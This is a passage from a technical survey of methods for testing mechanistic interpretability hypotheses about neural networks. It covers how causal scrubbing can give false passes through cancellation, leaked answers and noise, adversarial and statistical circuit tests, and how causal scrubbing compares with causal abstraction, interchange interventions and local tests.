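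Both examples depend on errors in the graph's output. If the second graph had no offset, its error would be 0, and every swap that changed the last element would increase that error. Cancellation is therefore a small risk for the parenthesis checker, whose original loss is 0.0003, and a larger one for language models, which can never predict text perfectly.

There is some evidence of how common it is in real models. *AtP* (2024), which presents a fast way to estimate the effect of patching each component, measured cancellation on indirect object identification. If $I$ is the effect of patching a component on one pair of prompts, its cancellation ratio is

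$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum I\right|}{\sum |I|},$$

where both sums run over all pairs. Effects of +3 and −1 give a ratio of 0.5, and effects that cancel completely give 1. The researchers found frequent cancellation, so they averaged the sizes of the effects and ignored their signs. Otherwise an important component could have looked irrelevant.

The simplest remedy is to look at the loss on individual inputs. In the second example, it falls from 2 to 1 on average for lists that end in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 for lists that end in −1. A reader of the study suggested averaging the absolute change in loss from run to run, which is 0.5 in the XOR example and 1 in the second. But this measure also penalises a correct hypothesis for failing to reproduce noise.

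### Swaps that supply the answer

Redwood Research constructed a case in which a false hypothesis makes a network look much better than it is. The network receives a number and a game mode, which is EASY half of the time and HARD the other half. It must answer with either the last bit of the number's hash (the output of a function that scrambles its input in a fixed but unpredictable way) or "I don't know".

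| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. A guess scores 0.5 points on average in EASY mode and −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, for an average score of 0.25.

Under the false hypothesis, the network behaves as it really does in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode. Suppose the current input is HARD and the correct answer is 1. The tester may swap in any input for which the hypothesis predicts the answer 1. If the network guesses 0 and 1 equally often on EASY inputs, half of these are other HARD inputs, on which it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which it guesses 1, which is correct for the original HARD input and scores 10. The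 average score on HARD inputs is now 5.

EASY inputs suffer slightly. Half of their replacements are EASY inputs with the same guess, still worth 0.5 on average, and half are HARD inputs, worth nothing. The scrubbed score is

$$\frac{5 + 0.25}{2} = 2.625,$$

more than ten times the real one. The extra points come from the test itself. To choose a replacement, the tester's program works out the correct hash, and the choice passes this information to a network that doesn't have it.

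This result by itself would make a tester suspicious, because the scrubbed score is so far above the original. But a gain on one task can hide a loss on another. Suppose the same network also performs a second task, and the hypothesis omits a component that contributes 2.375 points on average to that task's score. The original total is $0.25 + 2.375 = 2.625$. Scrubbing removes the 2.375 points but raises the game's score to 2.625, so the total doesn't change. The hypothesis gets a perfect score despite being wrong about both tasks. Reporting the score for each task separately would reveal both mistakes.

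### Noise that shrinks under separate draws

A surplus can also arise without any outside information. Suppose two parts of a network contribute noise $u$ and $v$ to its output. If the noise is unrelated to the rest of the error, it adds its variance to the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(u + v) = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, v).$$

If a hypothesis requires $u$ and $v$ to be drawn from different inputs, the last term disappears. When the two are positively correlated, this makes the scrubbed network less noisy than the real one, as happened when the interference term in the one-neuron model was split in half. Drawing $k$ equal pieces separately cuts the variance to $1/k$ of its original value, so 100 pieces would remove 99% of it. If the noise adds 0.4 to the loss, splitting it in two would lower the loss by 0.2. The hypothesis could also omit a mechanism whose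 absence raises the loss by 0.2, and its score would not change.

Using one shared draw for all the unimportant inputs to a node prevents the simplest version of this problem. The problem remains when the correlated terms feed different nodes, or when the hypothesis matches each term to its own node.

Similarly, for the parenthesis checker, experiment 3a drew head 2.1's input at each position from a separate string. Experiments 3d and 3c also split the input at each position and drew the parts from different strings.

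| Experiment | Source of head 2.1's input at each position | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | One string that agrees on the horizon test | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% |
| 3d | One agreeing string for attention layer 0 and both MLPs, and a random string for the rest | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% |
| 3c | A separate agreeing string for each of those three, and a random string for the rest | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% |

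The scores rise down the table as the hypotheses become more specific, because the misleading signs of imbalance that lowered the score in 3a have less effect. Head 2.1 receives such a sign at full strength when one string supplies the whole input, but the sign is often too diluted to matter when it comes from only one of several strings.

Chan and colleagues concluded that the gains were not legitimate. If 3c were true, taking the whole input from one agreeing string would also be harmless, and experiment 3a would have had a loss close to the model's. Hypothesis 3c therefore can't be better supported than 3a. This problem can't be detected from the score alone, because experiment 3b, which made a genuine correction to the horizon test, had a loss of 0.68, practically the same as 3c.

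A good defence is to test the same claim twice, once with the terms taken from one input and once with each term drawn separately, and to treat any improvement from the additional swaps as a warning. The two runs should differ in nothing else. In experiments 3a and 3d, for example, the output of attention layer 1 came from a different string at each position. Using one string for all positions raised the loss, so if the two experiments had differed in this respect, that effect would have been mixed up with the effect of splitting the input.

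### Claims that the data cannot separate

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always agree on the dataset, because both features split the inputs into the same groups. Features that usually agree are almost as hard to distinguish. Suppose a network uses a true-or-false feature A, and the hypothesis has a similar feature B instead. If A and B disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, spread evenly over both values of B, a swap that preserves B changes A with probability $2d(1-d)$. For $d = 0.02$ that is about 4% of swaps, which may lower the score very little. The equal-count test in the parenthesis study was a mistake of this kind, and the hypothesis that included it still scored 88%.

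To tell the features apart, researchers can add inputs on which they differ, such as strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but begin with a closing one. This also changes the dataset, and therefore the behaviour that the hypothesis is supposed to explain. Redwood Research notes that how much it matters to confuse the features depends on the kind of reliability someone needs.

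Components that work against the behaviour cause a different problem. A model may have a rule of thumb that usually works and other parts that suppress it when it would fail. On data where the rule always works, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example, since they lower the score of the correct name. Suppose that, on such data, the rule adds 3 to the score of the right answer, an inhibitor subtracts 1, and a third component adds 1, for a total of 3. A hypothesis that includes only the rule also gives 3 if the replacements for the other two average to zero.

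If the two omitted parts cancel on every input, as in the earlier example with three sine components, comparing outputs can't reveal the omission, but replacing the parts one at a time can. Replacing only the inhibitor raises the score to 4, and replacing only the third component lowers it to 2. Under the hypothesis, neither part matters, so either change is evidence against it. Adding data on which the rule fails would also show what the inhibitor does.

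A hypothesis can also pass because it describes a different algorithm that gives the same results. For example, checking whether $1/x < 1/y$ is equivalent to checking whether $x > y$ when both numbers are positive. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested this with two ways of calculating a true-or-false answer from a pair of digits between 1 and 9. The graph used one, and the hypothesis described the other in a single node. The scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels.

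Whether this is a false pass is debatable. One reader objected that the hypothesis covers only the information that leaves the node, and is correct about that. Scheurer and colleagues agreed, but said that the distinction is easy to miss when one algorithm seems the obvious choice. The distinction also matters outside the test data, because the two rules in the example above disagree on 2 and −3. They wrote that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". The remedy is a more specific hypothesis, like those for the sum in 24 orders.

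### An adversary who adds structure

In a comment on the same study, Buck Shlegeris described causal scrubbing as a way to work out one especially strong prediction of a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps together won't change the average output. Some false hypotheses pass because a false hypothesis can still make true predictions. A failed prediction is stronger evidence, since a true hypothesis should not make false predictions. Shlegeris regretted that the original posts had called the method a test of hypotheses instead of presenting it as a way to get a prediction to compare with the truth.

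A hypothesis also makes many weaker predictions, since it implies that any selection of the permitted swaps is harmless. A tester could look for the selection that makes the hypothesis look worst. Redwood Research outlined a scheme of this kind in 2022, based largely on ideas from the Alignment Research Center. After someone proposes a hypothesis $h_1$, an adversary responds with a second hypothesis $h_2$ that describes additional structure in the network. The tester then scrubs the network with the join of the two, which permits a swap only if both $h_1$ and $h_2$ permit it. If the two interpretation graphs have the same shape, the join is a graph of that shape in which each node holds a pair of values, one from each interpretation. A large change in the result means that $h_1$ left out something important.

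In the guessing game, the adversary would add the game mode. HARD inputs could then replace only HARD inputs, and the score would return from 2.625 to 0.25. In experiment 3c, the adversary would require all the terms at a position to come from the same string. This would turn 3c back into experiment 3a, which scored 77%.

The cancellation examples show that the adversary's exact powers matter. One author of the 2023 study expected that looking at the worst permitted experiment would catch both. A reader had suggested another kind of adversary, who picks a single replacement for all the inputs in a group, and pointed out that this is not equivalent to a join. Neither adversary catches both examples:

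| Example | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Worst join | Worst single replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Sum plus 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For XOR, the adversary can preserve the first bit only on inputs whose second bit is 1. The graph is always wrong on those inputs, so their loss returns to 1 while the loss on the rest stays at 0.5. A single replacement achieves nothing, because each group contains one input whose answer is 0 and one whose answer is 1.

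For the sum, the scrubbed error is 2 plus the new last element minus the old one, which is never negative. Forbidding swaps doesn't change how often +1 and −1 occur, so the average error stays at 2 under any join. But replacing every last element with +1 gives errors of 2 and 4, which raises the average to 3.

An adversary who could choose the worst replacement for each input separately would catch both, with losses of 1 and 3. The same author expected a maximum to be a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. It would also exaggerate harmless noise, as even a join can. Suppose a network's error is $r - n$, where $r$ and the noise $n$ are independent and each is +1 or −1. The mean squared error is 2, and resampling the noise leaves it at 2. If the adversary preserves the noise only on inputs where it increases the error, the result rises to 3, although the claim that the noise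 is random is correct. The defender would then have to respond with more structure, and the two could continue until they had described the noise in full.

Redwood left the scheme unfinished mainly because either side may rewrite the network's graph as another that computes the same function, and the two sides' graphs may be incompatible. If one represents the calculation as quicksort and the other as merge sort, for example, there may be no intermediate values to match. Rewriting is too useful in practice to forbid, and the Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it. Redwood also had no firm way to reward specific hypotheses, and expected people to find the resulting explanations incomprehensible. It suspected that a check that rejects every false explanation is NP-hard, which would rule out any efficient general procedure unless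 P equals NP.

### Worst cases in published circuits

Later researchers used a simpler kind of adversarial test, searching for the inputs on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), co-written by one of the developers of causal scrubbing, examined the whole range of differences between a circuit and its model instead of the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, ran each circuit on all million pairs with everything outside it resampled, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output.

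| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring (names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than (completes a span of years with a later year) | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases had patterns that suggest how to improve the circuits. For indirect object identification, many involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Components outside the circuit may become active only in such contexts. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the real prompt didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit's top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

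These figures come from a harsh version of the test, in which everything in the replacement prompt could change. The usual replacement prompt for indirect object identification changes only the names and keeps the object and the place. The dataset also had only eight objects, so there may be worse failures that it can't reveal.

The two researchers also worked out how many samples such a search needs. To get an upper bound on the $p$-th percentile (with $p$ written as a fraction), the tester takes a slightly higher percentile of the sample, $p + \epsilon$. With $n$ independent samples, the bound holds with probability

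$$F\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. For the 95th percentile with $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, 1,282 samples are enough for 95% confidence. The true maximum is beyond the reach of random sampling.

Measuring outputs doesn't remove every false pass. Geng and colleagues found that KL divergence sometimes ranks the worse of two circuits higher. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the wrong ranking reversed in 96. This suggests that some circuits score well because they happen to work with the replacement activations. The type of replacement also had a large effect. For the greater-than task, resampling activations gave the wrong ranking in 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits, while replacing activations with zeros did so in 53.4%.

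### Statistical tests

Other work asks whether a circuit's score is better than chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits against three strict criteria:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's.
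- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters more than a connection from a randomly added path.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs met all three criteria. The induction circuit met the second and third, the docstring circuit met only the third, and the indirect object identification and greater-than circuits met none. Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect object identification circuit, or about half of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

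The circuits still did far better than random ones. Those for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. So the circuits contain much of the right structure, but also parts they don't need.

The equivalence criterion has the same weakness as average loss. A circuit that scores better than the model on half of the inputs and worse on the other half satisfies it, however different their outputs are. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

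Researchers have also compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a simpler check. Its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, so the researchers used mean ablation and then confirmed that ablating the supposedly relevant parts destroys performance. This check catches a hypothesis that includes parts the network doesn't use, but not one that omits parts it does use. A reader had suggested that causal scrubbing also include swaps that should change the network's behaviour. Redwood Research replied that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could put the network in states it never normally reaches, so even a correct explanation might fail.

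Searching for failures creates a statistical problem of its own, because an average over deliberately chosen bad cases no longer describes the original dataset. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, solves this with weights. Let $\Pi$ be the distribution of swaps that the claim is about, and $\tilde q$ one that favours suspected failures. The tester draws from the mixture

$$q = (1 - \alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q$$

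and multiplies each result by $\Pi/q$, which can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about half of the swaps target likely failures, no result counts more than double, and the weighted average still estimates the original quantity. Asiaee adds confidence intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks the results or decides to stop. They make the estimate trustworthy, but if the quantity is an average loss, cancellation can still hide in it.

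*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a check on the whole process of finding an explanation. The researcher applies the same process to $B$ randomised versions of the network and counts how many of the resulting explanations score at least as well as the real one. If the count is $m$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 99 randomised networks gets an equally good score, the p-value is 0.01. A search that always returned a lookup table would get a perfect score on every network, so its p-value would be 1. This test is a useful safeguard for automated searches, which could otherwise exploit any of the weaknesses above.

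The circuit a search finds can also depend on chance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist for circuit claims that covers held-out data, random baselines and stability across random seeds, and counts missing evidence as a failure. In the paper's demonstration, an explanation of a toy circuit for indirect object identification met most of the criteria but failed the checks for repeated runs and for how the search broke ties. Another run might therefore have produced a different circuit that scored equally well.

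## Choosing between causal scrubbing and causal abstraction tests

Causal abstraction is another approach to testing explanations of a neural network. As in causal scrubbing, the researcher writes the explanation as a graph, matches it to parts of the network, and swaps activations between inputs. But in causal abstraction, the researcher also makes the same changes in the explanation and checks whether it still agrees with the network. The two approaches can give different results for the same hypothesis, so the researcher has to decide which test suits the claim.

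### Intervening and translating

The theory of causal abstraction describes when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains, and Atticus Geiger and collaborators at Stanford have applied it to neural networks since 2020. *Causal Abstraction*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, is their fullest account. The theory suits neural networks well because, unlike with the weather, an experimenter can set any value inside a network exactly.

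Let $G$ be the network's graph and $I$ the interpretation. An intervention $u$ fixes some of the values in $G$, and $\omega(u)$ is the matching intervention on $I$. Write $V(G_u)$ for the values of all the nodes of $G$ after the intervention. A translation $\tau$ turns the network's activations into values of the interpretation, for example by reading −7 as "false" and 2 as "true". The interpretation is a causal abstraction of the network if

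$$\tau\big(V(G_u)\big) = V\big(I_{\omega(u)}\big)$$

for every intervention that has a counterpart in $I$. On the left, the tester intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the tester translates the intervention first and then carries it out on the interpretation. The translation has to leave the output as it is. Otherwise it could turn every output into the same value, and the interpretation would have nothing to explain.

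*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a task about four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. The interpretation has nodes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ for whether the first and second pairs match, and an output node for whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to work this way. They matched four neurons in its first hidden layer to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$, and confirmed by computer that the equation holds for activations taken from any of the 81 possible inputs.

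### Interchange intervention accuracy

Checking the equation directly requires a translation for every node, which researchers seldom have. An interchange intervention avoids the problem. The tester runs the network on a base input but gives one node its activation from a source input. In the interpretation, the tester gives the matching node its value from the same source. Only the two outputs then have to agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of random interchange interventions for which they do:

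$$\text{IIA} = \Pr\big[\text{output of } G_u = \text{output of } I_{\omega(u)}\big].$$

The correct answer is false for both the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), since each has one matching pair and one that doesn't match. If the tester takes $Y_2$ from the source, both $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are true, and the interpretation's answer becomes true. The network should then also answer "true", although it answers "false" on either input alone. A network that solved the task in some other way would probably fail this test.

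An IIA well above zero can still be meaningless. Suppose the researcher matches $Y_2$ to a neuron that the network ignores. Swapping the neuron never changes the network's answer, so the outputs agree whenever the base and source have the same value of $Y_2$. If the three shapes are equally likely, a pair matches one third of the time, and the IIA for this neuron is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%.$$

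IIA needs a baseline, as loss recovered does. It also depends on how the tester chooses the base and source inputs, which the definition doesn't specify.

Even an IIA of 100% doesn't prove that the equation holds. Suppose a node stores only whether $z_1$ exceeds 3, but in the interpretation it stores $z_1$ itself and a later node makes the comparison. The outputs agree after every swap, but the activation is the same for $z_1 = 5$ and $z_1 = 8$, so no translation can recover $z_1$ from it.

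Early versions of the interchange test swapped one node at a time and accepted some false hypotheses. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives an example in which a network checks whether a number $b$ lies between 5 and 10. Five identical nodes each make the whole check, and the output is their majority vote. In the false interpretation, two nodes check only that $b \ge 5$, two check only that $b \le 10$, one makes the whole check, and the output is true if at least four nodes are true. Swapping any single node never changes either output, so the interpretation passes. Swapping two at once can expose the mistake, and later versions of the test, which allow several swaps at once, reject the interpretation. Causal scrubbing also detects the mistake. With the inputs 1, 7 and 18, the network answers "true" on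 a third of ordinary runs but on only 11/48 (about 23%) of scrubbed ones.

### Swaps that change a feature

Causal scrubbing swaps an important node's activation only between inputs that give the node the same value under the interpretation, so the interpretation's answer never changes during the test. In the example with four shapes, a scrubbed run could replace one mismatched pair with another, but it could not change the answer from false to true.

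Causal scrubbing leaves some claims about the later steps of a calculation untested. Suppose nodes P and Q both compute whether the first number exceeds 3, and the network outputs true if either node is true, but the interpretation requires both to be true. P and Q agree on every real input, and every swap that causal scrubbing allows keeps them in agreement, so the interpretation gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention can make P false while Q stays true, and then the network outputs true while the interpretation gives false.

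This error makes no difference on real inputs, but it would mislead someone who planned to change the network's answer by editing P, so whether it is worth catching depends on the purpose of the explanation. One of the developers of causal scrubbing commented that the restriction to unchanged values is not fundamental to the method, but that nobody had yet written up an extension that removes it.

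### Comparing the network with itself

In causal scrubbing, the interpretation determines which swaps are allowed, but the tester never looks at the interpretation's output. The tester compares the network's loss with and without the swaps. This is convenient when the interpretation and the network have different types of output. For instance, the interpretation of the parenthesis checker outputs "balanced" or "unbalanced", while the quantity to explain is a loss. An interchange test would need an extra step at the end of the network to convert its output into one of those two labels.

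The disadvantage is that causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to an interpretation whose answer is wrong every time. Suppose a network returns true if $z_1$ or $z_2$ exceeds 3, and an interpretation is correct except that it reverses the final answer. Its IIA is 0%, but its causal scrubbing score is still perfect because relabelling doesn't affect that score.

A reversed label would be easy for a reader to spot, but it could mislead someone who relies on an automatically found interpretation to predict what the network will do.

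### Mixing more inputs

Because causal scrubbing gives every path its own copy of the input, one run can contain combinations of activations that ordinary interchange interventions can't produce. Suppose the input $x$ is 0, 1 or 2. Node P passes on $x$, and node Q passes on both P's value and $x$. The output node R receives three numbers, one from P and two from Q, and returns 1 only if all three are different. On any real input the three numbers are identical, so the network always returns 0.

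An interpretation in which P and Q are constant and the output is always 0 has an IIA of 100%, because no interchange intervention gives R three different numbers. If P and Q get their activations from different inputs, the two numbers in Q still come from the same input and are equal. Swapping only P also changes the first number in Q, which then equals P's.

In the treeified graph, the copy of P that feeds Q can have a different input from the copy that feeds R, and Q's direct input can differ from both. The three numbers are then independent, and they are all different in

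$$\frac{3 \times 2 \times 1}{3^3} = \frac{2}{9}$$

of runs. The average output rises from 0 to about 0.22, and causal scrubbing rejects the interpretation. Jenner and colleagues call treeification the one respect in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods.

### Averages and individual outputs

Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs run by run, while causal scrubbing compares two averages. In the XOR example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a false interpretation passes causal scrubbing because differences cancel out in the averages. Comparing individual outputs exposes it, because the graph and the interpretation give different answers on half of the inputs.

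This difference is independent of the other three. A tester could score scrubbed runs individually, or treeify a network and compare averages of interchange interventions. Jenner and colleagues point this out, and Erik Jenner suspects that the current combinations are largely historical accidents.

### A local test

Jenner and colleagues compare both methods with a third, locally consistent abstraction, which checks one step of the computation at a time. This method is part of Jenner's wider project, set out in *Research agenda*, to describe the algorithm behind a computation without irrelevant details.

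Let $X$ be a node of the interpretation and $c(X)$ its counterpart in the network. The functions $f_X$ and $f_{c(X)}$ compute these nodes from their parents, and $a$ stands for the activations of the parents of $c(X)$. The condition is

$$f_X\big(\tau(a)\big) = \tau\big(f_{c(X)}(a)\big).$$

Translating the parents' activations and then taking one step in the interpretation must give the same value as taking one step in the network and then translating the result. The tester doesn't need to know the translation in advance, because a program can try to learn it. The hypothesis passes if any translation that leaves the output unchanged meets this requirement.

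If the condition holds for every node and every possible activation, the whole interpretation is a causal abstraction. The two tests can give different results when the tester uses only activations from a particular dataset or accepts approximate agreement.

When an interpretation matches a chaotic system only approximately, a local test and a test that compares final outputs can give very different results. Suppose the network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the interpretation makes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test finds only a small error. Over a long simulation the differences grow until the final positions are unrelated, and the test that compares final outputs finds the interpretation completely wrong. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses would probably prefer the local test.

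Learning the translation can be difficult. For example, a node might scramble its input with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, while under the interpretation, the node holds the original input. A correct translation then exists, but no program could find it in a reasonable time.

### Hypotheses that divide the tests

Three kinds of hypothesis show the disagreements most clearly.

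An interpretation can have one node for every node of the network, each of which stores everything it receives. Under this interpretation all the information at every node matters, so causal scrubbing allows no swaps that change an activation, and the interpretation gets a perfect score. The other tests reject it because its output is a bundle of stored inputs instead of an answer.

The hypothesis would pass the interchange test if its last node were changed to recompute the network's answer from the stored inputs. The outputs would then agree after every swap, and the IIA would be 100%, so measuring IIA doesn't rule out hypotheses that put the whole calculation in one node. The local test would still reject the hypothesis whenever a network node discards information, because no translation could recover that information from the node.

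**Inventing a circuit.** Suppose a network adds two numbers and multiplies the sum by zero, so its output is always 0. In one possible interpretation, the first node checks whether the first number is prime, and the output is 0 either way. No swap can change either output, so this interpretation passes both causal scrubbing and the interchange test. The local test rejects it. The sum 8 can come from 3 + 5 or 4 + 4, so a translation would have to map the same activation to both "prime" and "not prime". A constant output is an extreme case, but an interpretation can pass the first two tests with an invented mechanism whenever that mechanism doesn't affect the answer.

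Interchange tests and causal scrubbing can both detect when an interpretation leaves out a duplicate part. Suppose two parts of a network make the same calculation and the network outputs their average, but the interpretation includes only one part and returns its value. On an input where both parts compute 6, the network and the interpretation both return 6, so the interpretation passes the local test. If the tester replaces the included part's activation with a 2 from another input, the network returns 4 and the interpretation returns 2, so it fails the interchange test. Causal scrubbing treats the omitted part as unimportant, so it might replace that part's activation with the 2 instead, which lowers the network's output from 6 to 4 and changes the loss.

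The results below use the earlier examples and a local test that takes all of a node's parents from one input.

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange test | Local test | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node carries everything along | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The final answer is reversed | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "Both" in place of "either" | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
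| Invented circuit before a constant output | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| One of two duplicates | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Constant nodes in the three-number network | Fails | Passes | Passes | Depends on the interventions |

In the last row, the equation for causal abstraction holds if every intervention uses activations that occur on real inputs. It fails if the tester may set Q directly to a pair such as (0, 1), which no real input produces.

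### Why the tests have no order of strictness

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest method, locally consistent abstraction as the second strictest and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. It cites the comparison by Jenner and colleagues for the local test, but that comparison doesn't support the ranking. An interpretation that leaves out a duplicate passes the local test and fails causal scrubbing, which couldn't happen if causal scrubbing were always more permissive.

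Jenner and colleagues say that an interpretation that meets the condition for full causal abstraction also passes the local test and the interchange test. They think there are probably no other implications between the methods, although they had not written out a counterexample for every pair. They also expect the methods to agree often in practice. The known disagreements are in constructed cases, so nobody has established how common they are in trained networks.

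A stricter test is not always better, because it makes acceptable explanations harder to find and often larger. Jenner hopes that strictness helps an explanation hold up on unfamiliar inputs, but doesn't know how much it helps. Too much strictness could harm anomaly detection. If an explanation of normal behaviour has to include the mechanism behind an unusual case to pass the test, it will still fit that case, and the detector will miss the anomaly.

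### Causal scrubbing within the theory

*Causal Abstraction* presents many interpretability methods as special cases of one theory. It describes an ordinary circuit claim with a model of only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has cut the connections outside the circuit. The claim is correct if the behaviour persists when those connections are cut.

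Causal scrubbing doesn't fit this scheme for two reasons. First, the interpretation determines the circuit, whereas in an ordinary circuit claim the researcher names it directly. A connection in the network belongs to the circuit if the interpretation connects the corresponding nodes. Second, causal scrubbing also makes swaps inside the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless describe causal scrubbing with the same three variables, except that the switch now indicates whether the network has been scrubbed. They don't use the interpretation as the high-level model, because the tester uses it only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. The test therefore doesn't show that interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the interpretation. In their theory, a perfect score proves that the behaviour survives scrubbing, but not that the interpretation is an abstraction of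 the network.

This is a fair account of what a score proves, and the reversed answer and the invented circuit show why the distinction matters. But the three-variable model makes causal scrubbing look more like plain ablation than it is. The swaps depend on the features the interpretation assigns to each node, so a low score is still evidence against those features.

*Causal Abstraction* also describes the score differently from Redwood Research, as the proportion of runs in which the outputs match exactly rather than a comparison of average losses.

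### The dispute over rewriting the network

The developer who commented on the comparison disagreed that treeification is stricter and preferred to call it more expressive. Treeification gives each path its own copy of a head, so a researcher can state that head 0 in layer 0 matters only to head 5 in layer 1.

The developer applied the same reasoning to rewriting the network's graph, because a transformer's usual division into heads and layers has no special status. The other tests could also run on a rewritten graph, but their users are not encouraged to do this.

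Jenner agreed about treeification but had doubts about rewriting. If any graph that gives the same outputs is allowed, researchers can state more hypotheses, but those hypotheses are no longer precise claims about the original computation. The developer replied that we care about the graph only because it shows causal relationships and breaks the network into smaller pieces. On this view, a hypothesis is mainly a source of predictions about behaviour, and treeification is just another rewrite, with extra inputs.

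The developer accepted that some uses call for limits on both. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, a single fact about the diamond lies upstream of all the sensors, and an anomaly detector might rely on there being only one such fact in the network. Treeification would copy that fact for every sensor and hide the feature the detector needs.

How far a researcher can rewrite the network's graph depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher can rewrite it extensively to predict when the network will keep performing well. But to claim that the network itself carries out certain steps, the researcher needs a graph that stays close to the network's own structure, whichever test they use.

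### Which test suits which claim

Causal scrubbing is the best choice for testing whether an explanation covers everything relevant to a network's performance on a dataset. It randomises whatever the explanation omits, so omitting a relevant mechanism usually raises the loss. Interchange tests often leave the parts of the network that aren't matched to the explanation running normally. In the four-shapes network, for example, Geiger and colleagues matched the first hidden layer to the interpretation and made no swaps in the second.

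Interchange interventions are better for testing whether a node holds a particular feature and whether changing that feature changes the answer in a predictable way. They test this directly, which is essential for anyone who plans to control a network by editing its activations. They also suit cases where the researcher knows which feature to look for but not where it is. For example, two neurons might hold two features in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so that swapping either neuron disturbs both features. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation that separates the features, so the tester can swap one and then rotate back. Causal scrubbing can test the resulting subspace only if someone supplies it.

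The local test suits a claim about the individual steps of an algorithm, especially when small errors grow over a long calculation. It can reject invented steps that have no effect on the output, but duplicates make it a poor test of completeness.

A claim to have found the whole mechanism needs more than one test. A practical approach is to run causal scrubbing first, to check whether the explanation omits anything important, and then to make interchange interventions at each node in the explanation, using source inputs on which the node's feature differs. These swaps can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, as Redwood Research warned, so a failure is most informative when the swapped activation still fits with the activations around it.

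## Deciding whether to use it: cost, successors and reception

Few projects run causal scrubbing in full, and even fewer follow it with interchange interventions. Most researchers who test a circuit now use a less demanding method, and Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability within months of publishing causal scrubbing. One reason is the resources it requires. Another is that the scores were lower than Redwood had expected, and people disagreed about whether this was evidence against the explanations or against the test.

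### Is the bar too high?

Neel Nanda, from the modular addition project, responded early to Redwood Research's main post. Nanda liked the idea of treating an explanation as a claim about which inputs are interchangeable, but worried that the method "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". Nanda also wondered how often well-meaning people would get good scores for false explanations. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examined that problem within four months, using software and computing resources from Redwood.

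Buck Shlegeris's view is that a true hypothesis's predictions should hold when tested, which leaves little room for a lower standard. This is hard to dispute when a hypothesis claims to be complete. But people who call a component an induction head often mean something weaker, such as that it does induction some of the time.

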